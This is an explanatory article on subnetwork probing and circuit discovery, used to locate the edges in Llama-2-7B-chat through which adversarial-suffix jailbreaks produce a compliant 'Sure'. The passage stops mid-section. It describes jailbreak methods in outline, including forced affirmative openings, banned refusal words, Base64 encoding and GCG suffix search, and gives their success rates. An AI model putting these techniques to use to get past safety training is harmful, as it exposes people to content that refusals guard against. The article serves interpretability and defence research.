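# Subnetwork probing for locating the parts of a language model that jailbreak prompts act through

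## What subnetwork probing is and where it came from

Subnetwork probing is a method for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. The researcher freezes the network's weights and adds a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each part that the method may switch off. Gradient descent, the procedure of small corrections used to train neural networks, then adjusts the mask to switch off as many parts as possible while the rest still produce the behaviour. Finally, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the parts with a 1 make up the subnetwork.

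*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced subnetwork probing to study what a language model had learned about grammar. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to trace how a model arrives at its next word. Researchers have since tried this second version on jailbreak prompts, which get a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

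### A transformer as a graph

The models discussed here are transformers, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network), which processes each position separately.

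*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components connect through a residual stream that runs through the whole model. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every head and every MLP layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back into it, and the stream does no processing of its own. A contribution therefore persists until some later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can use what layer 5 adds just as layer 6 can.

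This justifies drawing the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one, not only to its neighbours. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use this graph and split each head's input into a query, a key and a value. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, has about 32,000 of these edges by the count of Conmy and colleagues.

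Each entry in a mask can stand for a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer or an edge. "Unit" here means whatever one entry switches on or off.

### Ablation and circuits

Researchers usually test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means removing it and looking at how the model's output changes. Later components still need a value in place of the unit's output, so researchers substitute zero, the unit's average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt.

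Ablating a head with zeros and ablating it with values from another prompt test different claims about the head. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers make the replacement prompt by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence. If they then run the model on the first prompt but give one head the output it had on the second, the head still carries whatever the two prompts share, such as that the text is an English sentence about a shop and that a name should come next. It loses only the information about which name came twice. Zeros would delete all of this information. They can also push the model into states that it never enters in normal use, and Miller and colleagues point out that earlier work had noted that zero is an arbitrary value for a unit.

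The result also depends on whether one ablates a component or an edge. Replacing a head's output changes the input of everything downstream, while replacing the value on one edge changes the input of only one recipient. Ablating edges therefore gives a more specific result but takes more compute.

A circuit is another name for a subnetwork, a set of units that is supposed to carry out some task. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the output with that of the full model. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. They can also ablate the circuit itself and see whether the behaviour goes away, which tests whether the model needs those units. Neither result implies the other, since a model may have a second way to produce the same answer.

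Most circuit work assumes that a model handles all examples of a task the same way, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers collect examples, search over all of them for a single circuit, and don't check this assumption. Some evidence suggests it is often wrong. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects, written to several templates, and looked for a circuit for each sentence separately. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues scored edges by gradients in a small model, so the result may not fully carry over to learned masks or larger models. But if subject–verb agreement splits this way, researchers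 need separate evidence that something as varied as jailbreaking has a single circuit.

### Jailbreak prompts

Developers train chat models first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests. The last stage is called safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. For example, a model that refuses to say which tools would cut down a stop sign may answer when other instructions are added around the question. *Jailbroken* counts any on-topic answer as a success, even an inaccurate one, because the paper is about how refusals fail.

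They offer two explanations. The first, competing objectives, is that developers have trained the model for several things that can conflict. In one of their attacks, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction, and pretraining then favours continuing with the answer because a refusal is very unlikely text after such an opening. On 32 harmful prompts, this worked on GPT-4 22% of the time. When the required opening was just "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%. In a second attack, the user forbids words common in refusals. This worked 25% of the time, but never when they inverted the rules to invite the model to apologize.

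Those controls are neat, but with 32 prompts the first comparison is between about seven successes and two, and the cheerful opening never worked on Claude v1.3. Combinations of simple attacks did far better, and the best one got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the prompts and Claude to answer 81%.

The second explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, the attack worked on GPT-4 34% of the time, compared with 3% for the same requests in plain English. It rarely worked on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 91% of the outcomes were unclear because the model could not understand the encoded text. This is what one would expect if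 the weakness comes from a capability that extends beyond the safety training.

Both explanations concern training and don't identify anything inside the model. Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 and Claude because those models are closed. They acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, and they suggest that later work might interpret the results of safety training mechanistically. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

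The need to examine a model's internals is clearest with adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string appended to a harmful request, which an automated search finds by changing tokens until the model complies. The result mostly reads as gibberish, so a human reader has little basis for guessing why it works, unlike with a role-play prompt.

Subnetwork probing can be used to find the attention heads, MLP layers and edges through which a jailbreak prompt produces a compliant answer. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, using adversarial suffixes and masks over edges.

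### The original method and its results on BERT

Cao, Sanh and Rush developed subnetwork probing to study what language models learn about language, not to study refusals. They wanted to fix a problem with probing, the dominant method for such research at the time. In ordinary probing, researchers freeze a model, feed it sentences, and train a small classifier on its internal representations to predict some property, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier succeeds, the representations presumably encode that property.

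But the classifier also learns. A linear classifier can't detect patterns that the model stores nonlinearly. A stronger one, with a hidden layer, may learn the task itself even from poor input, in which case its accuracy reflects the classifier as much as the model.

Cao and colleagues proposed looking for a subnetwork of the model that already performs the task, by setting some of the model's weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. An on/off choice for each neuron leaves much less room to learn something new than an added layer of trainable weights does. They still had to add a classification head to turn the model's final representations into part-of-speech labels, which the model doesn't output itself, and they trained that head together with the mask that determines which weights are kept.

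They tested subnetwork probing on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google with twelve layers and 110 million weights, and compared it with an MLP probe with one hidden layer. The three tasks were tagging parts of speech, dependency parsing (working out which word each word depends on grammatically, and in what role) and recognizing named entities such as people and places. They ran both probes on the trained BERT and on two copies, one with its layers reset to random values and one with its word embeddings reset as well. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the copies, where there is little or nothing to find.

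| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

On the trained model, the subnetwork scores higher than the MLP probe on every task, by ten points in parsing. The claim that it scores lower on random models is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. With everything reset, the subnetwork does far worse than the MLP probe on named entities, but the gap in parsing is only three points, and it vanishes when only the layers are reset. On parts of speech, the subnetwork scores slightly higher than the MLP probe on both reset models, contrary to the claim. The parsing gap also depends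 on how strongly the training pushes units off. Cao and colleagues tried four strengths, and at two of them the subnetwork on the fully reset model scored above the MLP probe's 42.81. A learned mask is therefore probably less able than an added MLP to perform well on a network that never learned the task, but it can still get some performance out of one.

They also compared the probes by size, measured as the number of bits it takes to write down what the probe has learned. A mask needs one bit per entry. With a mask so coarse that each entry switched a whole weight matrix, 72 bits in all, the subnetwork probe still did well on parts of speech and parsing, while the MLP probe's accuracy had already dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. (The count leaves out the classification head, which both probes had.)

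Cao and colleagues noted what they called an auxiliary benefit, which later researchers took up: a mask shows where in the model the surviving weights are. They made each mask as sparse as possible while keeping accuracy within 10% of a fully retrained BERT, then counted the attention weights that survived in each layer. The surviving weights sat lowest in the model for parts of speech, higher for dependencies, and higher still for named entities. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers layer by layer. In a control with the layers reset to random values, the surviving weights spread evenly over all of them, which suggests that the pattern comes from what BERT learned and isn't an artefact of the search.

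### Three changes that made it a circuit finder

Conmy and colleagues wanted to automate the slow part of circuit research, in which a person ablates one piece after another to see which can be removed. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal barely changes the result. They made three changes to subnetwork probing so that they could compare ACDC with it.

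They dropped the classifier because a language model that predicts the next token already produces the output of interest. That output doesn't need to be translated into labels, so they could train the mask without adding anything to the model.

They changed what the mask trains towards. Cao and colleagues had rewarded correct labels. Conmy and colleagues reward agreement with the full model, measured by KL divergence. If $p_G(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to the next token $t$, and $p_H(t)$ the probability that the masked model gives to it, then

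$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_t p_G(t)\,\log\frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The change was made partly to allow a fair comparison with ACDC, which used the same measure. The subnetwork now has to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes, and doing the task better than the model doesn't improve its score. Nobody has to supply right answers either, which is convenient for jailbreak prompts because they have no right answer in the usual sense.

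The third change concerns what happens to a unit that the mask switches off. In the original its weights became zero. Zeros make sense for someone who wants to shrink a network, but for the reasons given above they are an awkward choice for someone who wants to know what it computes. Conmy and colleagues left the weights alone and edited the units' outputs. For a prompt $x$, a replacement prompt $x'$ and a mask value $z$, the unit passes on

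$$z\,a(x)+(1-z)\,a(x')$$

where $a(\cdot)$ is its ordinary output on each prompt. At $z=1$ the unit works normally, at $z=0$ it behaves as if the model were reading the other prompt, and in between it passes on a blend, which is what lets gradient descent move the mask gradually.

Of the three, this one has the clearest evidence. Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had worked out by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With values from another prompt, subnetwork probing scored 0.82 on the John-and-Mary task, 0.94 on completing Python documentation and 0.81 on comparing years. With zeros, it scored 0.49, 0.43 and 0.16. The comparison isn't neutral, because the people who found those circuits had mostly ablated with averages or other prompts, and Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-made circuits probably contain errors. Zeros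 are also not always worse. On two tiny transformers compiled to run a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with values from other inputs.

Conmy and colleagues also repeated the random-network test. All their methods matched a trained network much more closely than a reset one. But subnetwork probing could also fit the reset network when it replaced masked components with zeros, and to some extent when it replaced them with values from another prompt. They took this as a sign that subnetwork probing is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist, more so than ACDC. The BERT table had shown the same weakness before the method was redesigned.

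In this version the mask covered components, and the researchers then counted an edge between every pair of components left on. Masks that switch edges on or off directly came later. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a software library with fast implementations of circuit searches, and Mehrbod and colleagues used its implementation of subnetwork probing to train their edge masks on Llama-2.

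Subnetwork probing after 2023 searches for units that are enough, with the rest ablated, to make the model respond as it normally would. The name no longer fits the method, which doesn't decode anything. "Probing" used to mean training something on a model's representations to find out whether they contain a piece of information. Safety researchers still use the word that way when they train a classifier on a chat model's activations to flag harmful requests. Such a classifier can succeed on information that the model never uses when it writes its answer.

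## Preparing the prompts, the target answer and the units to be masked

Before training a mask, researchers must choose the prompts, the part of the answer that the subnetwork must reproduce, the units that the mask can switch off, and the values that replace them. These choices define the behaviour under study. "Being jailbroken" is too vague to train on, and Conmy and colleagues note that a vague behaviour gives a mix of circuits that is harder to interpret. Mehrbod and colleagues studied the much narrower question of how Llama-2-7B-chat comes to start its answer with "Sure" when a harmful request ends in an optimized suffix.

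### The jailbreak prompts

The two datasets use harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks on chat models. The general dataset covers many kinds of harm, including drug synthesis, racist websites and trafficking in endangered species. The other contains only requests about hacking and stealing.

For each request, Mehrbod and colleagues searched for a suffix with an improved version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack. GCG starts from a filler string, such as a row of exclamation marks, and uses the model's gradients to choose token swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The researchers then put the request and its suffix into Llama-2's chat format, after a system prompt (a standing instruction) that describes the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant.

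The study used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 50 to test it. The number 100 came from Conmy and colleagues, who used that many sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 has to continue with a later year. Those sentences vary little, so 100 cover the task well. Jailbreak prompts that each end in a different string of gibberish vary far more, and 100 may not be enough.

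The hacking dataset is more uniform. The examples in the paper are requests for a plan, approach or methodology for breaking into a state archive, repository or registry, and are nearly paraphrases of one request. This makes a single circuit easier to find, but finding it tells us less about jailbreaks in general. The test is also weaker if paraphrases of a request appear in both the training and test prompts, and Mehrbod and colleagues don't say how they divided the prompts. A stricter test would hold back whole requests from training, or use suffixes from a different attack.

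Adding, removing or swapping a few examples with the same meaning can change the resulting circuit unpredictably, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes a procedure that can be wrapped around any search method to guarantee some stability. Since nobody can include every way of phrasing a task, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for it, or reliably predict how changing the circuit will affect the model's response to a newly phrased prompt. This is a serious problem for a defence against jailbreaks, because attackers look for new phrasings. At a minimum, researchers should repeat the search on different samples of prompts and see which units keep appearing.

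Researchers also need to check that every jailbreak prompt gets the full model to comply. If the full model refuses one, a mask trained to match it learns to reproduce the refusal. Mehrbod and colleagues don't report how often the full model complied with their prompts.

### What a target of "Sure" selects

Each prompt in the Llama-2 study comes with the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a methodology". Mehrbod and colleagues used only the first token, "Sure", in most of their searches and the first three, presumably "Sure, here", in some.

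With a one-token target, the search compares the masked model with the full model only at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. With a three-token target, it also compares them after "Sure" and after "Sure,". Mehrbod and colleagues trained their masks with KL divergence, so the target tokens only determine where the models are compared, and the masked model has to match the full model's probabilities at those points. The search doesn't use anything the model would write after the target.

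We focus on the opening of the answer because it is easy to define and takes little compute. The forced cheerful openings that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 suggest that it also affects the rest of the answer. GCG usually searches for suffixes that make such an opening likely.

A chat model may begin its answer with "Sure" when someone asks for a bread recipe, as well as when it complies with a jailbreak prompt. To produce the word, the model has to detect that the user has finished, that a reply is due, and that a conversational English opening fits. A subnetwork that reproduces "Sure" on jailbreak prompts can therefore consist largely of units that do this for every request. Using "Sure" as the target also misclassifies some answers, since a model can say "Sure" and then decline, or give harmful instructions without saying it.

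Part of the circuit may simply copy "Sure" from the prompt. At least two of the suffixes in the paper contain the letters "sure". Language models have attention heads that copy words from earlier in the text, so GCG may have selected those letters because they make "Sure" more likely in the answer. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by putting the same letters into harmless prompts and checking whether the same edges carry them.

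Ablating the circuits found with a three-token target produced more refusals than ablating those found with a one-token target. The benefit of the two extra tokens isn't obvious, because once the model has written "Sure," the word "here" is easy to guess.

Researchers could instead measure the difference in logits between "Sure" and the start of a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot". Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a signal that an answer should start now, cancels out. However, a search can make this difference too large. On the John-and-Mary task, Conmy and colleagues found that subnetworks could reach a logit difference of over 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Such a subnetwork performs the task more strongly than the model does, so it doesn't describe the model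 accurately. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence as the least flawed of the measures they tried.

Neither measure is good at finding units that work against the behaviour. GPT-2 has heads that lower the score of the correct name, and ACDC never found them when it optimized the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at a setting so permissive that it also kept many heads that earlier work hadn't included in the circuit. In a jailbroken model, the equivalent would be heads that still push towards refusal after the attack has succeeded. Safety researchers would want to know about those heads, but a search for the units that produce "Sure" could miss them.

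### Contrast prompts

To separate the jailbreak from the affirmative opening, researchers need prompts that have one without the other. Three kinds are useful:

| Contrast prompt | Expected answer | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful request without a suffix | Refusal | Everything that the suffix adds, including its length and strangeness |
| The same request with a suffix that fails | Refusal | What distinguishes a working suffix from other gibberish |
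| A harmless request | "Sure" or something similar | What the model uses for any affirmative opening |

Refused requests can supply the replacement values for ablation. Conmy and colleagues define the task with two sets of prompts, one where the model shows the behaviour and one where it does not, and take the replacement values from the second. If the model still outputs "Sure" after a researcher ablates units with values from refused requests, the remaining units must be carrying the suffix's effect.

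Harmless requests can't be used like this because the model would already say "Sure" to them. The search could switch off every unit, replacing it with its value on a harmless request, and still match the target. Instead, researchers can train a second mask on harmless requests and compare it with the jailbreak mask. Units that appear only in the jailbreak mask might be specific to jailbreaks. Two searches for the same behaviour can also disagree, so researchers should first measure how much jailbreak masks trained on different prompts differ.

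*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to these experiments, advises trying a range of contrast prompts because each gives different information. Mehrbod and colleagues used none of the three in their search. Their circuits therefore show what is enough to produce "Sure" after an optimized suffix, but not how much of this the model would also use for a recipe.

### Why suffixes are hard to match

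A comparison prompt is easy to write for the John-and-Mary task because researchers can change the names and keep every other word in place.

An adversarial suffix has no comparable part to change, because GCG selects the tokens for their combined effect and nobody knows which property of the string makes it work. Deleting the suffix shortens the prompt, so the tokens that close the user's turn move to earlier positions. When researchers ablate with values from another prompt, they usually take each value from the same position in that prompt. If the positions don't line up, a head's output on a word in the request may replace its output on a punctuation mark, and any change in the answer could come from the mismatch.

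Filling the gap with random tokens equalizes the length but also changes the content. The GCG search itself may be a better source of matched prompts. Standard GCG swaps tokens in a string of fixed length, so the search also produces failed suffixes of the same length as the successful one. Comparing the last failure with the first success, which can differ very little, would show what the final swaps did, but not how the whole suffix came to work. Attacks that only change the tense of a request are easier to match, which is why ASGuard, a later defence against them, can use paired prompts.

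Differences in prompt length also cause problems when a circuit distinguishes token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that combining the scores of position-specific edges across prompts requires each position to play the same role in every prompt, which is unrealistic for most datasets. It suggests dividing prompts into labelled spans and treating each span as one position, however many tokens it has. Jailbreak prompts divide naturally into a system prompt, a request, a suffix and the closing tokens of the user's turn.

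Mehrbod and colleagues avoided these difficulties by replacing ablated edges with zeros, which requires no comparison prompt at all.

### Weights, neurons, heads or edges

Cao and colleagues masked BERT's individual weights. Doing the same in Llama-2-7B would take about seven billion mask entries. Masking weights also limits the choice of ablation, because a weight is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with its value on another prompt would change nothing.

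The activations of neurons inside the MLP layers do change with the prompt, and there are far fewer neurons, in the hundreds of thousands. But a mask over neurons alone leaves out the attention heads, the only components that can move information from the suffix to the position where the answer begins.

With attention heads and whole MLP layers as units, the mask has only 1,056 entries, because each of the 32 layers has 32 heads and one MLP. It is the easiest of these masks to read and train. However, a head that the jailbreak uses may also send its output to dozens of later layers for other purposes, and the mask can only keep or remove the head's whole output.

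A mask over edges can keep a head's connection to one recipient and drop the rest. Miller and colleagues show that two components can both matter when the connection between them doesn't, so researchers can't simply infer the edges from a mask over components, the way Conmy and colleagues did. Researchers could go further and mask complete paths from input to output, but this is rarely practical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

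Mehrbod and colleagues chose edges as the units to mask, and report 1,592,881 of them. The model's structure determines this number. The edges run from the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers to the query, key and value inputs of each head, the input of each MLP layer, and the final output.

If the layers are numbered from 0 to 31, then layer $l$ comes after the embedding and $l$ complete layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP. Its heads can therefore receive input from $1+33l$ sources. They have $32\times 3=96$ inputs between them, so the number of edges into queries, keys and values is

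$$\sum_{l=0}^{31}96\,(1+33l)=96\,(32+33\cdot 496)=1{,}574{,}400$$

The MLP in each layer comes after that layer's heads, so it has 32 more possible sources, or $33(l+1)$ in all:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{31}33\,(l+1)=33\cdot 528=17{,}424$$

The output can receive input from the embedding and from all 1,056 components, which adds 1,057 edges. The three numbers add up to 1,592,881.

Mehrbod and colleagues ablated circuits with 5% of these edges (about 79,644) and drew diagrams of circuits with 0.05% (about 796). Percentages make these circuits sound smaller than they are. The 5% circuit has more than twice as many edges as the whole of GPT-2 Small. ACDC kept just 68 of GPT-2 Small's edges for the task of continuing a prompt with a later year.

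About 1.52 million of the edges, or 96%, run from one attention head to another, so a random selection of edges would consist almost entirely of connections between heads. Finding many such connections in a jailbreak circuit therefore isn't evidence that jailbreaks depend on attention. To test that, researchers would have to compare the circuit with random ones of the same size.

A mask this large can also easily fit peculiarities of the 100 prompts used to learn it, because it has almost 1.6 million on/off choices. The penalty on circuit size reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the test prompts matter more here than for a mask over 1,056 components.

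The masks in the Llama-2 study don't distinguish token positions, so each edge is on or off for the whole prompt. Conmy and colleagues ran into this limitation in a small model that completes Python documentation, where earlier researchers had found one head doing different jobs at two positions. A circuit without positions couldn't show this. In a jailbreak, a head might read the harmful request at one position and the suffix at another, and the mask alone wouldn't show it.

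### What to put in place of an ablated unit

Replacing a masked unit's activation with an average or with its value on another prompt preserves what the prompts share, while replacing it with zero doesn't. The choice of replacement therefore determines how much of the behaviour the circuit has to explain.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At every position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about positions, which is the same for every string. If researchers ablate this edge by replacing its value with its value on another string, nothing changes, so the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. If they replace its value with zeros instead, the model loses the position information and fails, so the edge does count as part of the circuit.

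This explains the poor scores that Conmy and colleagues reported on their two compiled models. They searched using replacement values from other inputs but compared the results with a circuit that is correct only when the replacement values are zeros. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the matching circuit, ACDC, subnetwork probing and a third method all recovered it perfectly.

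If the masked units were set to zero, the circuit would have to contain everything the model needs to write "Sure", including its handling of English and the chat format. If they took their values from a refused request, the circuit would only need to contain what turns a refusal into compliance, which seems closer to what most people mean by a jailbreak circuit. In *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, a forum discussion of the paper by Miller and colleagues, one commenter suggested that a clear enough question has one correct kind of ablation, and that zeros are right for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Someone replied in agreement and added that values from another prompt bias the model towards that prompt's answer. Here that answer would be a refusal, so the circuit would have to overcome a push towards refusing.

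Replacing the activations of masked units with averages avoids a bias towards any single prompt, but researchers must decide which prompts to average over. An average over successful jailbreaks would preserve what they have in common, including whatever makes the model say "Sure". A search could then mask the units responsible without making that answer less likely. Averaging over refused requests, or over a mixture, avoids this problem.

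*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, describes another option, optimal ablation, which replaces a unit's output with a constant vector, the same for every prompt. The vector starts as the unit's average output, and gradient descent then adjusts it to minimise the model's task loss with the replacement in place. This needs no matched prompt, which makes it attractive for suffixes. But if the researcher fits the constant on successful jailbreaks alone, the constant itself can push the model towards "Sure". The search could then discard the unit that normally provides this push, because the constant reproduces its effect.

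Zeros are the simplest option, but they may be especially damaging in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models, with several kinds of ablation. In models with at least 410 million weights, the circuits gave the right answer at most 0.5% of the time when the researchers set edges outside them to zero, and 35–90% of the time when they set the outputs of whole components to zero. Mehrbod and colleagues also set edges to zero, in the much larger Llama-2-7B. Their masks may cope better because they trained them with zeros in place, and so selected edges that work under those conditions. Still, the model produced nonsense when they kept the circuit ablated for a whole answer, as one would expect if zeros damage more than the jailbreak.

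The best safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a different kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros in its main experiments, then repeated them with averages. The results can differ greatly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) looked for the later-year circuit in a Llama chat model, using a method related to edge attribution patching, which scores edges by gradients. When the researchers changed both the ablation and the way they combined scores across prompts, the resulting circuit had a Jaccard similarity of 0.086 to the typical one, meaning that of all the edges in either circuit, fewer than 9% were in both. The ablation may account for only part of this difference, and the experiment didn't use learned masks.

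### How much the choices change a circuit's score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment: the level of detail in the graph; whether to ablate components, edges or paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether the experiment removes or restores information; and whether it acts on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

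For jailbreaks, removing information would mean running a successful jailbreak prompt, replacing the values everywhere outside the circuit with those from a refused request, and checking that the model still outputs "Sure". Restoring it would mean running the refused request, inserting the circuit's values from the successful jailbreak, and checking that the model outputs "Sure". The second experiment is less strict because the inserted values come from an intact run and can already contain information that reached them through edges outside the circuit.

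To see how much such choices matter, Miller and colleagues took a circuit for the John-and-Mary task that other researchers had worked out by hand, and tested it in several ways. If $M$ stands for the logits of the full model and $F$ for those of the ablated one, the score is

$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}}-F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}}-M_{\text{incorrect}}}\times 100$$

where the incorrect answer is the other name in the sentence. A score of 100 means that the circuit prefers the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does. The original study had reported 87, ablating components with averages and treating token positions separately.

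| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
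| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of the reverse | Much higher |

For the same circuit in the same model, some combinations scored above 100 and others scored below 0. The test that best fits the original hypothesis, which uses edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100. Miller and colleagues conclude that if the original researchers had used another method, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have chosen different edges.

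Two other circuits were just as sensitive. The circuit for completing Python documentation scored much better when its ablated edges were given averages than when they were given values from other prompts. A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays did well with averages but fell to 0% with values from another prompt, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the ablated model towards a wrong answer. With averages, even a completely ablated model got about a third right by chance. A jailbreak circuit would have the same problem with values from a refused request, and its score would mean little without a fully ablated model's score for comparison.

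An average can also hide large differences between prompts. On the John-and-Mary task, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme cases scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but failed to match it on many individual sentences. Jailbreak prompts are far more varied, so researchers should report the spread as well as the mean.

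Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and testing a circuit with specific token positions at those positions. Otherwise, they think there is often no single correct method, and they ask researchers to state exactly what they did. The Llama-2 study is reasonably clear by this standard. It ablated edges by setting them to zero, did not treat token positions separately, and made its comparison over one or three answer tokens. Its faithfulness results can't be compared directly with those of a study that made other choices.

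### What AutoCircuit provides

AutoCircuit, the library from Miller and colleagues, makes such comparisons easier. It can replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and it can ablate any set of edges in a single run of the model.

*How to do patching fast*, a post introducing the library, explains the trick. Since each component's input is a sum, the program can replace the value on one edge just by adding the difference between the new value and the old one to the recipient's input. If $a_s$ is the output of source $s$, $\tilde a_s$ its replacement and $z_{sd}$ the mask value for the edge from $s$ to destination $d$, the destination receives

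$$\tilde x_d=x_d+\sum_s (1-z_{sd})\,(\tilde a_s-a_s)$$

where $x_d$ is the sum of the sources' outputs before replacement. (AutoCircuit's code reverses the numbers, so that 0 leaves an edge alone and 1 replaces it.) Because the whole calculation is differentiable, standard software can compute how a small change in each mask value would affect the output, and gradient descent can train all of the values together.

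This is fast but takes memory, because the program must store every source's output at every token. Llama-2-7B has 1,057 sources, each with an output of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens requires about 433 million numbers. Another practical advantage of zeros in a large model is that they don't require a second set of the same size, as values from another prompt do.

A page of the library's guide, *3) Other Features*, describes tools for running circuits of increasing size and measuring the KL divergence of each. If all prompts begin with the same text, the library can also process that text once and reuse the result. This suits jailbreak prompts that share a system prompt, but the mask then acts only on the tokens after the shared text. A circuit found this way can show how the model uses the system prompt when processing later tokens, but not how it processes the system prompt itself.

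## Training the mask

Training determines which edges to keep so that the subnetwork reproduces the target chosen earlier. In the Llama-2 study, this means 1,592,881 on/off choices.

### The trouble with on/off choices

A model with $n$ edges has $2^n$ possible masks. For Llama-2, that number has about 480,000 digits, so no computer could try every mask. ACDC tests the edges one at a time, but the effect of removing an edge depends on which others remain. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both destroys the behaviour.

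Gradient descent adjusts all the entries together, moving each a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the masked model is from what the researcher wants. This requires a loss that changes slightly when an entry changes slightly. Suppose an edge is on whenever a trainable number $\theta$ is above zero. Raising $\theta$ from 2 to 2.1 leaves the edge on and the output the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The output changes only when $\theta$ crosses zero, and the change there is abrupt.

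One could instead let each entry take any value between 0 and 1 and penalize the sum of the entries. This makes the loss smooth, but training can lower the penalty by turning many edges down to a value like 0.3 instead of keeping some and removing others. A model with a million edges at 0.3 doesn't contain a circuit in any useful sense, and rounding them all to 0 would break the model.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, worked on the same problem, but their goal was to shrink image classifiers during training. They wanted to penalize the number of nonzero weights (the $L_0$ norm), regardless of their size. This number changes in jumps, as an on/off switch does, so they made each switch random and trained the probability that it is on. The expected number of nonzero weights then changes smoothly with the probabilities.

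The model's output is harder to differentiate, because each mask entry is still either on or off on any single run. Researchers can estimate the gradient from many random on/off masks, but Louizos and colleagues point out that such estimates are very noisy. They therefore drew the mask entries from a distribution they named the hard concrete distribution, which often gives exactly 0 or 1 and otherwise gives a value in between. Cao and colleagues adopted it for subnetwork probing, where the model's weights stay frozen.

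### The hard concrete distribution

Each edge $i$ has one trainable number, $\theta_i$. At every training step, the program draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes the mask entry $Z_i$ from it:

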